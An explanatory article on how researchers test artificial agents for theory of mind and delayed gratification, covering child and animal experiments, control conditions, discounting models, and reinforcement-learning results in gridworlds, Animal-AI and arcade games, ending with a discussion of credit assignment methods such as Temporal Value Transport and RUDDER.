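# Tests of theory of mind and delayed reward in artificial agents, and what they establish

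## The two abilities and how an artificial agent is tested for them

Delayed gratification means forgoing a smaller reward now to get a larger one later. Psychologists have tested young children for it since the late 1960s. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute perceptions, knowledge, beliefs and goals to others, and to use these attributions to predict what others will do or to decide how to act. It got its name in 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have it, and researchers have since looked for it in children, apes, dogs and crows. More recently, computer scientists have used both kinds of experiment to test artificial agents, which are systems that repeatedly receive observations and choose actions.

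A tester can't observe either ability directly and has to infer it from behavior, such as a child leaving a marshmallow alone or an agent moving to the left-hand box. An agent that stays still for a hundred steps may be waiting for a larger reward, or it may never have learned to move.

### Two experiments on children

*Cognitive and Attentional Mechanisms in Delay of Gratification* (Mischel, Ebbesen and Zeiss, 1972) reports the experiment that gave the marshmallow test its name. An experimenter showed a nursery-school child a marshmallow and a pretzel stick, asked which the child would rather eat, and then said he had to leave the room. If the child waited for him to return, the child could eat the preferred food. The child could ring a bell to bring him back at any moment, but then got the other food. These children were not offered the familiar choice between one marshmallow now and two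 later. The score was the number of minutes the child waited before ringing the bell, up to a maximum of 15. Children who sat facing both foods with nothing to do waited less than half a minute on average. Those with a toy spring to play with waited 8.59 minutes, and those whom the experimenter had encouraged to think of fun things waited 12.12. In a later experiment, with the food out of sight under a cake tin, four children who were given no instructions averaged 12.86 minutes. The groups were small, ten children at most, but the differences are very large and hard to explain by anything except the set-up.

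The best-known test of theory of mind is the false-belief test, in which the subject predicts how another agent will act on a belief the subject knows is wrong. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the procedure in 1983, and *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) used the puppet version now called the Sally-Anne test. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where she will look for the ball. The correct answer is the basket, where Sally last saw it. Five-year-olds easily answer correctly, while three-year-olds pick the box, where the ball really is, according to *1985 paper on the theory of mind* (Saxe, 2008). The experimenter also asks about the characters' names and the ball's true location, to distinguish a child who misjudges Sally's belief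 from one who has not followed the story.

### A reinforcement learning agent in a grid

Reinforcement learning means training an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can; the standard textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A simple setting for this is a gridworld, a board of square tiles on which an agent moves one step at a time. In one example, from *Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning* (2022), each tile is empty, a wall, lava or the green goal. The agent faces north, east, south or west, and at each step it can turn left, turn right or move forward. A run, called an episode, ends when the agent reaches the goal, enters lava or has used up 100 steps. Reward is a number that the environment returns after each action. Here it is zero except at the goal, where it equals 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ 100), so an agent that takes 20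 steps to get there earns 0.82 and one that takes 80 earns 0.28.

Training produces a policy, which is the rule the agent uses to turn its observations into actions. The policy is usually a neural network, and at first it is close to random. When an episode brings more reward than usual, the training procedure adjusts the network to make the actions in that episode more likely. Over many episodes, the random behavior tends to disappear. Training also requires a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for every step of delay. A reward of 1 that lies ten steps away counts as about 0.35 with a discount factor of 0.9, and about 0.90 with a factor of 0.99. Engineers usually fix this number before training starts, so an agent that takes a small early reward may simply be making the best choice under its discount factor.

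Most such agents see only part of the board, a condition called partial observability. In a maze from *Blockwise Sequential Model Learning for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the map is 9 × 9 tiles and the agent sees a 7 × 7 window, with three numbers per tile for object, colour and state. Two different situations can produce the same observation, so the agent may need to remember what it can no longer see.

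Tests of theory of mind must restrict what another agent can see, because an agent that always saw the whole board could not hold a false belief about it. *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2022) describes such a test, modeled on a food-competition experiment with chimpanzees. Its gridworld, Standoff, contains a second agent scripted to remember where it saw treats and head for the best one. Gates block this agent's view at moments the experimenter chooses.

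### Three kinds of system

Some of the systems that researchers have tested did not learn from reward. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) gave a neural network, ToMnet, records of agents moving about a gridworld. They trained it to predict what those agents would do, see and believe by correcting its predictions against labelled answers. ToMnet collects no reward and makes no moves of its own. A language model is trained on vast amounts of text, so a tester has to describe the grid in words and prompt the model for an answer or its next action. For *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (2023), researchers simulated two agents, Red and Green, and a ball in a main room with three side rooms, then described the events in sentences.

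A result for one of these systems is weak evidence about the others. If ToMnet predicts a false belief correctly, then the record of past moves holds enough information for the prediction. An agent that learns from reward gets no corrections to its predictions, and has to discover from occasional treats that the other figure's view matters at all. Michelson (2023), in *Theory of Mind*, found that off-the-shelf reinforcement learning algorithms learned to navigate in Standoff, but none did consistently well on the tasks that measure theory of mind. These early baselines show what those agents had learned from reward alone, but not what a network trained with labels could have learned from the same scenes.

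Language models have a different kind of advantage, because their training text probably included the test. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, point out that stories of the Sally-Anne type are common in training text, so a correct answer may come from a remembered plot. They cite an experiment that deliberately searched for difficult variants, on which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 9%, though adults also have trouble with some altered versions. A correct answer also doesn't show that a model would act on it. Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, tested seven frontier models in a simulated household. On the hardest tasks, the models averaged 45.0% on direct questions about beliefs but scored 0.0% at completing tasks that required them to act on beliefs. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists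 safety tuning, access to tools and system instructions among the factors that can change an artificial system's score but don't arise when testing children.

### Tests without words, and what a control is for

The usual Sally-Anne test requires a subject that understands a story and a question. A policy network that has only ever received coloured tiles as input understands neither. Researchers who study animals have the same problem, so they design tests in which the animal's choice is the answer, such as which container a dog searches or which piece of food a chimpanzee approaches. An artificial agent can make the same kind of choice by moving on a grid.

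Animal researchers have also long made mistakes that agent testers can learn from, both overrating and underrating animals' abilities. Early studies concluded that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects, because the dogs failed when a treat was moved inside a container to a new hiding place. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) explains that the container had distracted the dogs, and that later studies with other measures suggest they do have the ability. An artificial agent is even easier to underrate in this way, since it starts out knowing nothing about doors, boxes or food. Michelson and colleagues therefore gave Standoff tutorial stages in which an agent can learn that boxes conceal things and that gates open without warning.

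The standard example of overrating is Clever Hans, a horse that answered sums in the early 1900s by tapping a hoof. His owner, Mr von Osten, maintained that he could calculate. *Clever Hans* describes how Pfungst tested this by holding up cards with numbers on them. Hans tapped correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present knew it. For example, he tapped 14 times for an 8 that no human had seen, and 8 times when the questioner knew the card. Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that tiredness or a bad mood could not explain the failures.

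The trials in which nobody knew the number are a control condition. A control changes only one thing, chosen because a simpler explanation depends on it. This lets researchers try to rule out what *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) calls a plausible null hypothesis, the claim one would expect to be true on existing theories. In this case the results were consistent with the simpler explanation but not with arithmetic.

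Pfungst put large blinders on the horse, Hans, to find out how the answers reached him. Hans got 2 of 35 answers right when he could not see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when he could. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners unknowingly made when his taps reached the right number. An earlier round with smaller blinders had nearly hidden his reliance on sight. In 39 of its 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted such trials as ones in which Hans had seen nothing, so the flawed control seemed to show that the horse needed no visual signal.

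Mischel and colleagues had a similar worry that children with a toy spring might stay in a room for a long time regardless of the reward. To check, they gave one more group the toy and another the pleasant thoughts, but no food to wait for. None of these 20 children stayed the full 15 minutes, while 10 of the 20 who had the same distractions and were waiting for food did.

Poor impulse control could also explain why a child fails the Sally-Anne test. The child may know what Sally thinks but be unable to resist pointing at the ball. Saxe describes a control for this that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally photographs the ball in the basket, Anne moves the ball, and the child predicts where it will be in the picture. This task is about as difficult, but it doesn't require reasoning about anyone's thoughts. Children with autism, who had failed the false-belief test in the 1985 study,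 passed this one, so poor impulse control is unlikely to explain their failure.

The same comparison gives a different result in a language model. Sahin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, stories about beliefs, stories about photographs, and snippets of Python code in which a copied list keeps its old values after the original changes. They then measured how much each of the model's attention heads (the components that move information between words) contributed to registering that a belief, a photograph or a copy no longer matched the world. Largely the same heads contributed in every case, with a correlation between the patterns of 0.76 for beliefs and photographs and 0.90 for beliefs and code. So two abilities that this control separates in children share much of their machinery in this model, although Sahin and colleagues leave open the possibility that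 it also has something specific to beliefs.

### Twenty-one tasks and no verdict

*Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021), a review from Vanderbilt University, covers 21 tasks from research on humans and animals, with the aim of rebuilding them as gridworlds. It groups most of the tasks by what the subject has to work out or do: preferences, perception, intent, knowledge, belief and deception. Mirror recognition and role reversal fall outside these groups. In one simple task, an adult grimaces at one food, smiles at another and holds out a hand, and the experimenter records which food an 18-month-old gives. The review also counts the control conditions in each study. The 1985 Sally-Anne study has three controls for one test condition, while a game in which children hide a penny in one hand has none, so anyone who copies a task still has to check whether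 it includes controls.

The review also includes a guess at which abilities some of the tasks require. For the Sally-Anne test, these are memory and the ability to attribute desires, sight and false beliefs to others, so an agent that fails could lack any of the four. A pass is no easier to interpret. Michelson and colleagues do not expect any test to give a result "as convenient as 'has ToM'", or even to show that a model can infer another agent's preferences, because every task is as open to interpretation and criticism with machines as it is with animals. They recommend running many variants of each task with every reasonable control, and using the one real advantage of artificial subjects, that researchers can record exactly what an agent perceived and how it was trained.

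Even a good control may rule out only some of the possible explanations for a result, as in a honeybee experiment that Michelson and colleagues describe. The ecologist James Gould carried foraging bees to a boat with flowers in the middle of a lake. The foragers flew home and danced the location, but no other bee went. When the boat was near the far shore, recruits came. The first foragers might have smelled of lake water, so the experimenters moved the whole hive to a field with flowers at the matching positions. Recruits that had not yet been outside still preferred the spot that corresponded to the shore, which rules out the smell. Michelson and colleagues take the bees to be reasoning about what other bees believe, but a bee that only checked the danced location against its own map of the area would behave the same way. Scores on other tests of this kind also need to be checked for alternative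 explanations.

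## Choosing a larger reward later: delayed gratification and discounting

Passing up a smaller reward now counts as delayed gratification only if taking it would prevent the agent from getting a larger one later. If the agent can take the small reward and still collect the large one, it doesn't have to give up anything to get the large one. If no small reward is on offer, the agent has nothing to resist, and the only difficulty is the delay. An agent that stands still without having learned that a larger reward exists isn't delaying gratification either, even if it then collects that reward.

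### Choosing once and continuing to wait

Someone who commits to $20 next month instead of $10 today decides only once, whereas the children in the marshmallow experiment had to keep choosing to wait, because they could ring the bell at any moment. In *Overcoming Temptation*, Sukumar, Ward and colleagues (2022) note that nearly all theories of such choices cover only the initial decision. They describe the marshmallow test as a Markov decision problem, the standard mathematical form for tasks in which an agent acts step by step. At each step the agent can take the small reward, which ends the task, or continue. It gets the large reward if it continues through the last step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same repeated choice to test language models.

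An agent that solves this problem exactly either takes the small reward at the first step or waits to the end. The large reward gets closer with every step, so its discounted value rises while the value of the small one stays the same. If waiting was worthwhile at the start, it is even more worthwhile halfway through. Many children, by contrast, wait for a while and then give in. A child's result on one occasion is also a poor guide to the next. Sukumar and colleagues cite a correlation below 0.30.

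Their model accounts for this with a variable for willpower, which drifts randomly from step to step. When willpower is low, the small reward gains in value. In one example, the large reward is twice the small one, the task lasts eight steps and the discount factor is 0.92. Without the drift, the large reward would be worth 1.12 times the small one at the first step, so the agent would always wait. With the drift, the agent sometimes gives in and takes the small reward, mostly early on. The rate of giving in then falls, partly because the agents whose willpower started low have already taken the small reward. McGuire and Kable found a similar decline in their reanalysis of data from children. The match is not conclusive, because they attributed the decline to the children's uncertainty about how long they would have to wait, combined with discount rates that vary over time.

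A standard reinforcement learning agent has no parameter for willpower, but it can still take the small reward partway through a wait, because many policies choose actions partly at random. A policy with a 1% chance of taking the small reward at each step will take it during a 19-step wait about 17% of the time. A tester who saw only those runs might mistake them for lapses of self-control.

### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

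Suppose an agent can have 1 point now or 2 points after 19 steps. Most reinforcement learning agents use exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ (gamma), once for each step of delay. The 2 points are then worth 2 × γ¹⁹ now, which exceeds 1 only if γ is above the nineteenth root of one half, about 0.964. At γ = 0.95 the later reward is worth 0.75 and the agent takes the single point, while at γ = 0.99 it is worth 1.65 and the agent waits.

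*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites a large body of evidence that humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount hyperbolically rather than exponentially. The formula is V = R/(1 + kD), where V is the present value, R is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k sets how steeply the value falls. With k = 0.1, 2 points after 19 steps are worth 2/2.9, or 0.69, so an agent that discounts this way takes 1 point now instead. If both rewards are delayed by another 20 steps, the agent prefers the 2 points.

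| Discounting | When the smaller reward is available | Value of 1 point | Value of 2 points, 19 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | now | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | in 20 steps | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | now | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | in 20 steps | 0.33 | 0.41 |

This is called a preference reversal. The hyperbolic agent at first prefers the later 2 points, but switches to the single point once that point is fewer than nine steps away. In a human example from Fedus and colleagues, many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, yet would choose $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million in 365. Exponential discounting can't produce a reversal, because adding 20 steps to both delays multiplies both values by the same γ²⁰, so the larger one stays larger.

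To detect a reversal, a tester has to offer the same pair of rewards at several distances in time and see whether the choice changes. The marshmallow test doesn't do this, since the small reward is available immediately throughout. A hyperbolic agent that chooses to start waiting in this test will also wait to the end, just as an exponential one would. So hyperbolic discounting alone doesn't explain why a child waits five minutes and then rings the bell.

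Fedus and colleagues base their case for hyperbolic discounting on a 1998 paper by Sozou, which treats discounting as a response to danger. A forager may die before it reaches a distant meal, so it should weight a future reward by the chance of surviving to collect it. If the risk per step is constant and known, the chance of survival shrinks by the same factor at every step, which is exponential discounting. If the risk is constant but unknown, surviving for a while is evidence that the risk is low. Averaging over an exponential distribution of possible risks with mean k gives a survival chance of 1/(1 + kD) after a delay D, which is the hyperbolic formula.

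With k = 0.1, an agent has a 34% chance of surviving the first 19 steps, but once it has survived 20 steps, its chance of surviving the next 19 is 61%. That is why the agent prefers the 2 points from a distance. An agent that reached the small reward and learned from having survived would value the larger one at 2 × 0.61 = 1.22 and carry on, so the danger argument doesn't justify the later change of mind. The hyperbolic agent stops because it restarts its calculation at every step, as if it had learned nothing about the risk on the way.

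### Two attempts to build other kinds of discounting into agents

A hyperbolic curve is a weighted average of many exponential ones, and Fedus and colleagues used this to build their agent. Its network learns to estimate what each action is worth under several values of γ at once, and a weighted sum of these estimates approximates the hyperbolic value.

They first tried the method in Pathworld, an environment where the agent makes a single decision about which path to follow. Path number i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i, so the fourth path takes 16 steps and ends in a reward of 4. In each episode, the environment draws a hidden risk of dying at each step. When the agent's k matched the true distribution of risks, its estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 or more for every single γ they tried. The advantage nearly vanished when they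 drew the risks from a uniform distribution instead (0.235, against 0.266 for γ = 0.975). Even in the matched case, an agent with γ = 0.975 picked the right path and only misjudged the paths' values. Since Pathworld involves only one decision, it can't show whether an agent would change its mind on the way.

They then added the method to Rainbow, a strong agent for Atari video games, and the new agent beat the original on 14 of 19 games. The improvement seems to have come from the additional learning of values under many discount factors, not from hyperbolic choices. A control agent that also learned these values, but chose its actions with a single ordinary γ, performed just as well.

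Martin and Jhala (2022), in *Dynamic Discounting in Decision-Making*, set out to model self-control with a game of capture the flag. An agent commands up to five units on a 9 × 9 map and has 2,000 steps to carry a flag back to its base. It earns 100 points for returning the flag, another 100 for winning, 1 for attacking an enemy flag holder and 0.1 for holding the flag. Martin and Jhala compared three discount functions, which they call geometric (γ^i for a reward i steps away), exponential (e^(−γi)) and hyperbolic. The geometric agents held the flag for 545 steps on average, compared with 251 for the exponential agents and 210 for the hyperbolic agents, and were less successful at returning it to base. Martin and Jhala interpret this as impulsiveness in the geometric agents and self-control in the others.

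The formulas don't support that interpretation. The functions Martin and Jhala call geometric and exponential both shrink by a constant factor per step, so both are exponential in the usual sense. At γ = 0.99, however, that factor is 0.99 for the geometric function and 0.37 for the "exponential" one. A reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value for the geometric agent, about 9% for the hyperbolic agent in its simplest form, and 0.005% for the "exponential" agent. If Martin and Jhala trained with the formulas as printed, the agents they credit with self-control gave far less weight than the geometric agents to a flag return even ten steps away. Steep discounting may have helped those agents learn in some other way. The results also varied widely within each group (545 ± 482 steps for the geometric agents), so even the difference in behavior is less certain than it looks from the averages.

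### Preferences and ripening rewards in Animal-AI

Animal-AI is a three-dimensional virtual arena in which researchers can give artificial agents tests modeled on animal experiments. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025) describes its latest version. The agent sees the arena from ground level and moves among walls, ramps and colored spheres that add or subtract reward. The environment comes with 900 test tasks in ten levels. One level, Preferences, has 30 tasks in three variants each, including Y-mazes, where the agent chooses between two arms, and delayed-gratification tasks.

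The new version also has ripening rewards, which are spheres that turn from grey to yellow as they gain value. The experimenter sets the starting value, the final value and the delay before ripening begins. The agent usually loses 1/t of a point per step, where t is the time limit. This penalty is meant to imitate the hunger of a laboratory animal. In an episode of 250 steps, an agent that waits 100 steps loses 0.4 points, so a sphere that ripens from 0.5 to 0.8 in that time isn't worth waiting for, even for an agent that doesn't discount future rewards. An experimenter who wants to test patience alone can turn off the penalty by removing the time limit.

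On Preferences, the two best entrants from an earlier competition, Trrrrr and ironbar, did about as well as children aged 6 to 10. Dreamer-v3, a more recent reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings, scored above chance. PPO, a common general-purpose algorithm, was at or near chance on most levels. The test conditions differed, however. The competition agents had not encountered the test tasks before, while Dreamer-v3 and PPO were trained on one of the three variants of every task and then tested on all three. Each of the 59 children played only four tasks per level.

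Voudouris and colleagues report one pass rate per level, with no separate score for the delayed-gratification tasks. An agent could therefore do well on Preferences just by picking the better arm of a Y-maze. Passing was also more likely on this level than on the basic food-finding one, perhaps because, as Voudouris and colleagues suggest, the walls leave less space to explore. The tasks date from the competition, before ripening rewards existed, so the scores probably don't involve them. The match with the children is not evidence that any of these agents waited for a larger reward.

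### DeceptiCoins and Flower

In *Deceptive Games*, Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) designed small arcade games to mislead game-playing programs. Several contain what they call a greed trap, a small early reward that draws the player into an action that makes a larger one unreachable. In DeceptiCoins, the agent can take a path with a few gold coins nearby or a path with more coins further away. A wall closes behind it once it enters either path, so it chooses only once. In Flower, seeds worth nothing grow into flowers worth up to 10 points. When the agent picks one, a new seed starts to grow as soon as the agent steps away. Flower tests whether the agent can keep waiting, because scoring well requires it to repeatedly leave half-grown flowers alone.

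Anderson and colleagues tested planning programs, which don't train in advance but use a copy of the game's rules to simulate the results of possible moves. Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, added agents trained by reinforcement learning. They used A2C, a popular algorithm at the time, and trained five agents per environment from different random starting points, for five million frames each. They compared these with six planners that had 40 milliseconds to decide on each move. Every program played each game about 150 times, with these average scores:

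| Program | DeceptiCoins, level 1 | DeceptiCoins, level 2 | DeceptiCoins, level 3 | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C (trained) | 5.0 | 3.79 | 2.0 | 228.86 |
| A* search | 3.36 | 3.54 | 1.33 | 604.99 |
| Greedy search | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.23 | 6.83 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.99 | 392.73 |
| NovelTS | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 298.51 |
| Return42 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 329.73 |
| YBCriber | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 300.73 |

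The DeceptiCoins levels are the same puzzle on increasingly large boards. The A2C agents learned to take the better path on the first two, though the second took them several times as long, but on the third they learned to take the worse path. On that board the agent starts right next to the worse path, so an untrained agent is very likely to enter it, and then it can only continue to the exit.

In Flower, the agents eventually got worse with practice. At first they were clumsy, so flowers had time to grow before an agent bumped into them. Their scores rose as they learned where the flowers were. Then they found a circuit through all the flowers and ran it faster and faster, until they were picking seedlings and their scores dropped. To recover, an agent would have had to slow down and accept less reward for a while, but nothing in its recent experience favored that.

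A* search scored more than twice as much, but this is weak evidence of patience. Bontrager and colleagues think the planners that beat A2C were probably worse at collecting flowers, like an untrained agent, which gave the flowers time to grow. They also note that newer variants of deep reinforcement learning might solve these games, so the scores don't establish a limit on what trained agents can do.

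The Flower result may also have a technical flaw. Bontrager and colleagues trained A2C with the set-up developed for Atari games, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI* (2018) had already tried on games from the same framework. Atari set-ups usually clip rewards. The wrapper described in Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers*, for example, turns every positive reward into +1 and every negative one into −1 by default. With clipping, a flower worth 1 point and a flower worth 10 would count the same in training, so training would reward the agent for picking flowers as soon as they were worth anything.

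Bontrager and colleagues don't say whether they clipped rewards. Results from another of their games, Invest, suggest that they didn't. Agents there learned to give up 3 points to get 5 later, which clipping would have turned into −1 followed by +1, leaving no net gain. Clipping wouldn't change the rewards in DeceptiCoins, where each coin is worth 1 point.

### Patch foraging

Biologists have long studied a similar problem in animals, called patch foraging. A bird feeding in a bush finds fewer berries the longer it stays, and at some point it does better to fly to a fresh bush, although it eats nothing on the way. According to the marginal value theorem, the bird should leave when the rate of reward in its current patch drops below the average rate for the whole environment, travel time included. An impatient forager stays too long, because leaving means giving up small rewards now for larger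 ones later.

Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, built a flat virtual world with two patches. A patch gives 1/30 of a point at first and about 1% less with each further step, and entering one patch refills the other. They trained 12 agents, three at each of four discount factors. On average, the agents left a patch after 122 steps, when its reward had fallen to about 30% of the starting rate, and then traveled for 58 steps without reward. Like animals, they stayed longer when the patches were further apart, by about 10 steps for each extra meter.

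The agents stayed an average of 15.8 steps longer than is optimal under the marginal value theorem. The theorem doesn't discount future rewards, but the agents did, so Wispinski and colleagues simulated the best leaving time for each agent's discount factor. The agents overstayed these times by an average of only 0.9 steps, which is not significantly different from zero. Most of their apparent impatience was therefore the correct response to their discount factor. The average somewhat understates their errors, though, because they stayed too long when the patches were 6 or 8 meters away and left too early at 12 meters, and these errors partly cancel out. People also overstay in computerized versions of the task, but by less after researchers account for discounting or attitudes to risk.

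### From waiting to self-control

An agent with γ = 0.99 that waits 19 steps for 2 points instead of taking 1 immediately meets the definition of delayed gratification. We can't infer self-control from this, because the discount factor already predicts it. The agent should wait up to 68 steps for a doubled reward, while one trained at γ = 0.95 should wait no more than 13. If a tester varies the delay and the agent switches where γ predicts, the discount factor fully explains the choice. It can also explain why an agent doesn't wait. In a marshmallow task from *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024), an agent with γ = 0.3 takes the candy immediately, because at that setting a doubled reward one step away is worth only 0.6 times the immediate one.

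Self-control in the everyday sense involves a conflict, such as the one Sukumar and colleagues create by letting willpower drift. An agent would provide better evidence of self-control if it were prone to preference reversals and guarded against them. For example, while both rewards are still far off, it might choose a route from which it can't reach the smaller one. Sukumar and colleagues mention Kurth-Nelson and Redish's model of this kind of precommitment.

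An agent can also fail because it never found the larger reward, even if it isn't impatient. Suppose an untrained agent is equally likely to take or leave the small reward at each step. It will wait for 19 steps about once in 524,000 episodes. If a second test lets it commit to the later reward with a single action, it will collect that reward in half of all episodes. The rewards, the delay and the discount factor are the same in both tests, but the agent will probably learn to wait only in the second.

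This is a likely explanation for the third level of DeceptiCoins. To check it, a researcher could start some training episodes inside the better path and then give the trained agent a free choice. If the agent took the better path, its earlier failure was due to insufficient exploration. Animal researchers use forced-choice trials, in which only one option is open, for a similar purpose. The Preferences level in Animal-AI includes some of these trials.

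In another experiment by Voudouris and colleagues, the agent had to press a button to release a reward. Dreamer-v3 did significantly better when it started directly in front of the button early in training. PPO never learned to press the button without this help. With it, PPO solved some layouts, but its overall score was still no better than chance.

The result in Flower is harder to explain. The agents picked valuable flowers early in training, so they had found the larger reward, but only because they were slow. They may never have tried waiting on purpose. Bontrager and colleagues list the learning rate and several other settings but not γ, so a reader can't calculate whether a full-grown flower was worth the wait to these agents.

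## Learning from a reward that arrives late: credit assignment and memory

An agent can miss a late reward even when no smaller one is on offer, because it doesn't connect the reward to the action that earned it. The credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky raised in 1961, is to work out which earlier action led to a later reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines it as learning, from limited experience, how much an action influences an outcome.

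Key-to-Door, a task from *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), is a good example. The agent starts in a room with a key, spends some time collecting apples in a second room, and then reaches a door with a reward behind it. The door opens only if the agent has the key. Picking up the key earns nothing at the time, but the first room has nothing else to collect, so an agent that leaves the key behind has not given in to any temptation.

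### Invest

Invest, from the same set of games as Flower, also delays the reward, but the agent must give up points first. The agent collects a few coins and can then walk onto one of three bankers, who takes some of its points, disappears, and returns later with a larger sum. The last column below gives the approximate discount factor at which the discounted repayment equals the amount the banker takes.

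| Banker | Takes | Pays back | Delay in ticks | Value of repayment at γ = 0.99 | Break-even γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 | 3.70 | 0.983 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 | 8.21 | 0.987 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | 4.05 | 0.992 |

Bontrager and colleagues trained five A2C agents with the software's default settings but don't report γ. All five agents ended up using only Green. If γ was 0.99, a common default, avoiding Blue was correct, because the agents would have given up 5 points for something worth 4.05. Avoiding Red was a mistake at that value. At γ = 0.985, avoiding both would have been correct. These calculations use unclipped rewards because clipping is unlikely in this game.

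The course of training suggests that valuation is only part of the explanation. While the agents were acting at random, they bumped into all three bankers and scored fairly well. They then learned to avoid the bankers, first Blue, then Red and finally Green, because the loss came immediately and the gain much later. Eventually they went back to Green. Since γ doesn't normally change during training, they had probably avoided Green because they failed to connect the repayment with the investment. The same failure may explain why they never went back to Red.

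The trained agents also behaved oddly while they waited. After paying Green, some ran to the top right corner of the board and others to the bottom right, where they stayed until the banker returned, then ran back to invest again. Waiting beside the banker would have let them reinvest sooner. Bontrager and colleagues noticed that the walk took about as long as the repayment, and concluded that the agents were using it to track the delay. This is plausible, because an agent that stands still sees much the same picture 5 ticks after investing as after 25. If it walks, its position shows how much time has passed. Bontrager and colleagues suggest that on a larger board, the agents might have learned to use the slower bankers too.

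They also call the walk a superstition, like the rituals that B. F. Skinner reported in 1948 in pigeons fed by an automatic device. On this account, the agents happened to be in the corner when an early repayment arrived, and little in their later experience discouraged them from going back. Both explanations could be true. A researcher could test the first explanation by training new agents on a version of the game with a visible countdown. If the new agents waited beside the banker, the walk probably served as a clock. Despite the detour, the original agents averaged 69.6 points, more than five of the six planning programs, although the best planner scored 190.12.

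### Why long delays are hard to learn from

Many reinforcement learning agents estimate a value for each situation, meaning the total discounted reward they can expect from then on. In the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, the agent corrects this estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation before the step, s′ is the situation after it, r is the reward for the step, and α is a learning rate that sets how far the estimate moves. If all the estimates start at zero, the one for s can change only when the step brings a reward or the estimate for s′ has already changed.

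In a corridor with a reward of 1 at the end, a learning rate of 0.5 and no discounting, only the last position before the reward has a value after the first episode, 0.5. The position before it reaches 0.25 after the second episode, and the one before that reaches 0.125 after the third. A position ten steps from the reward gets its first value, about 0.001, in the tenth episode. Further episodes raise these estimates, but Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2019) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed to correct them can grow exponentially with the delay.

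The A2C agents in Invest learned from five-step stretches, so each update could pass credit for a repayment back up to five steps instead of one. Credit still took about six updates to reach an investment with Green, 12 with Red and 18 with Blue.

An alternative is the Monte Carlo method, which credits each action with all the reward that follows it in the episode. An early action gets credit for a late reward after a single episode, but it also gets credit for rewards it did not cause. In one of Hung and colleagues' tasks, the reward from apples has a variance of 630, or a standard deviation of about 25 points, while the reward at the end is worth 10. The agent can therefore learn very little from a single episode about whether an early action helped. It has to average over many episodes, and it needs more of them when the apple rewards vary more.

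A lower discount factor reduces this noise by giving less weight to everything far in the future, including the reward the agent is supposed to learn about. The apple phase lasts 30 seconds at 15 steps per second, or 450 steps. A reward 450 steps away keeps 41% of its value at γ = 0.998, but only about a hundred-millionth at γ = 0.96.

### Three ways to carry credit back

Hung and colleagues' method, Temporal Value Transport, uses the agent's memory to assign credit across the time spent on the apples. The agent stores a compressed record of every step and later retrieves the records that help it predict reward, giving each a weight. At the door, the prediction depends on whether the agent has the key, so the agent learns to retrieve the moment when it was near the key. If a retrieval is strong enough, and the retrieved moment is more than 1/(1 − γ) steps in the past, the algorithm multiplies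 the value the agent now predicts by the weight and a constant, and adds the result to the reward at the earlier moment. Training then continues as if picking up the key had earned an immediate reward.

Temporal Value Transport was tested on Active Visual Match, in which the agent has to find a colored square in a two-room maze, collect apples for 450 steps and then choose the matching color from four squares. When each apple was worth five points, only the agents with Temporal Value Transport learned to look for the square. An agent with the same memory but no transport wandered about, and could match the color only if it had happened to see the square. The method also worked with a 60-second apple phase. It can hurt performance in tasks that don't need it, by sending value back to irrelevant moments, and on one standard task an agent with transport did slightly worse than the same agent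 without it.

RUDDER turns credit assignment into a prediction problem. Arjona-Medina and colleagues train an LSTM, a neural network that carries a running summary of the past from step to step, to predict an episode's total reward. It learns from completed episodes and makes a new prediction at every step. RUDDER then gives each step a reward equal to the change in the prediction. If the prediction rises from 10 points to 15 when the agent picks up the key, that step receives 5 points. A correction at the end keeps the episode's total reward the same, so the best policy also stays the same.

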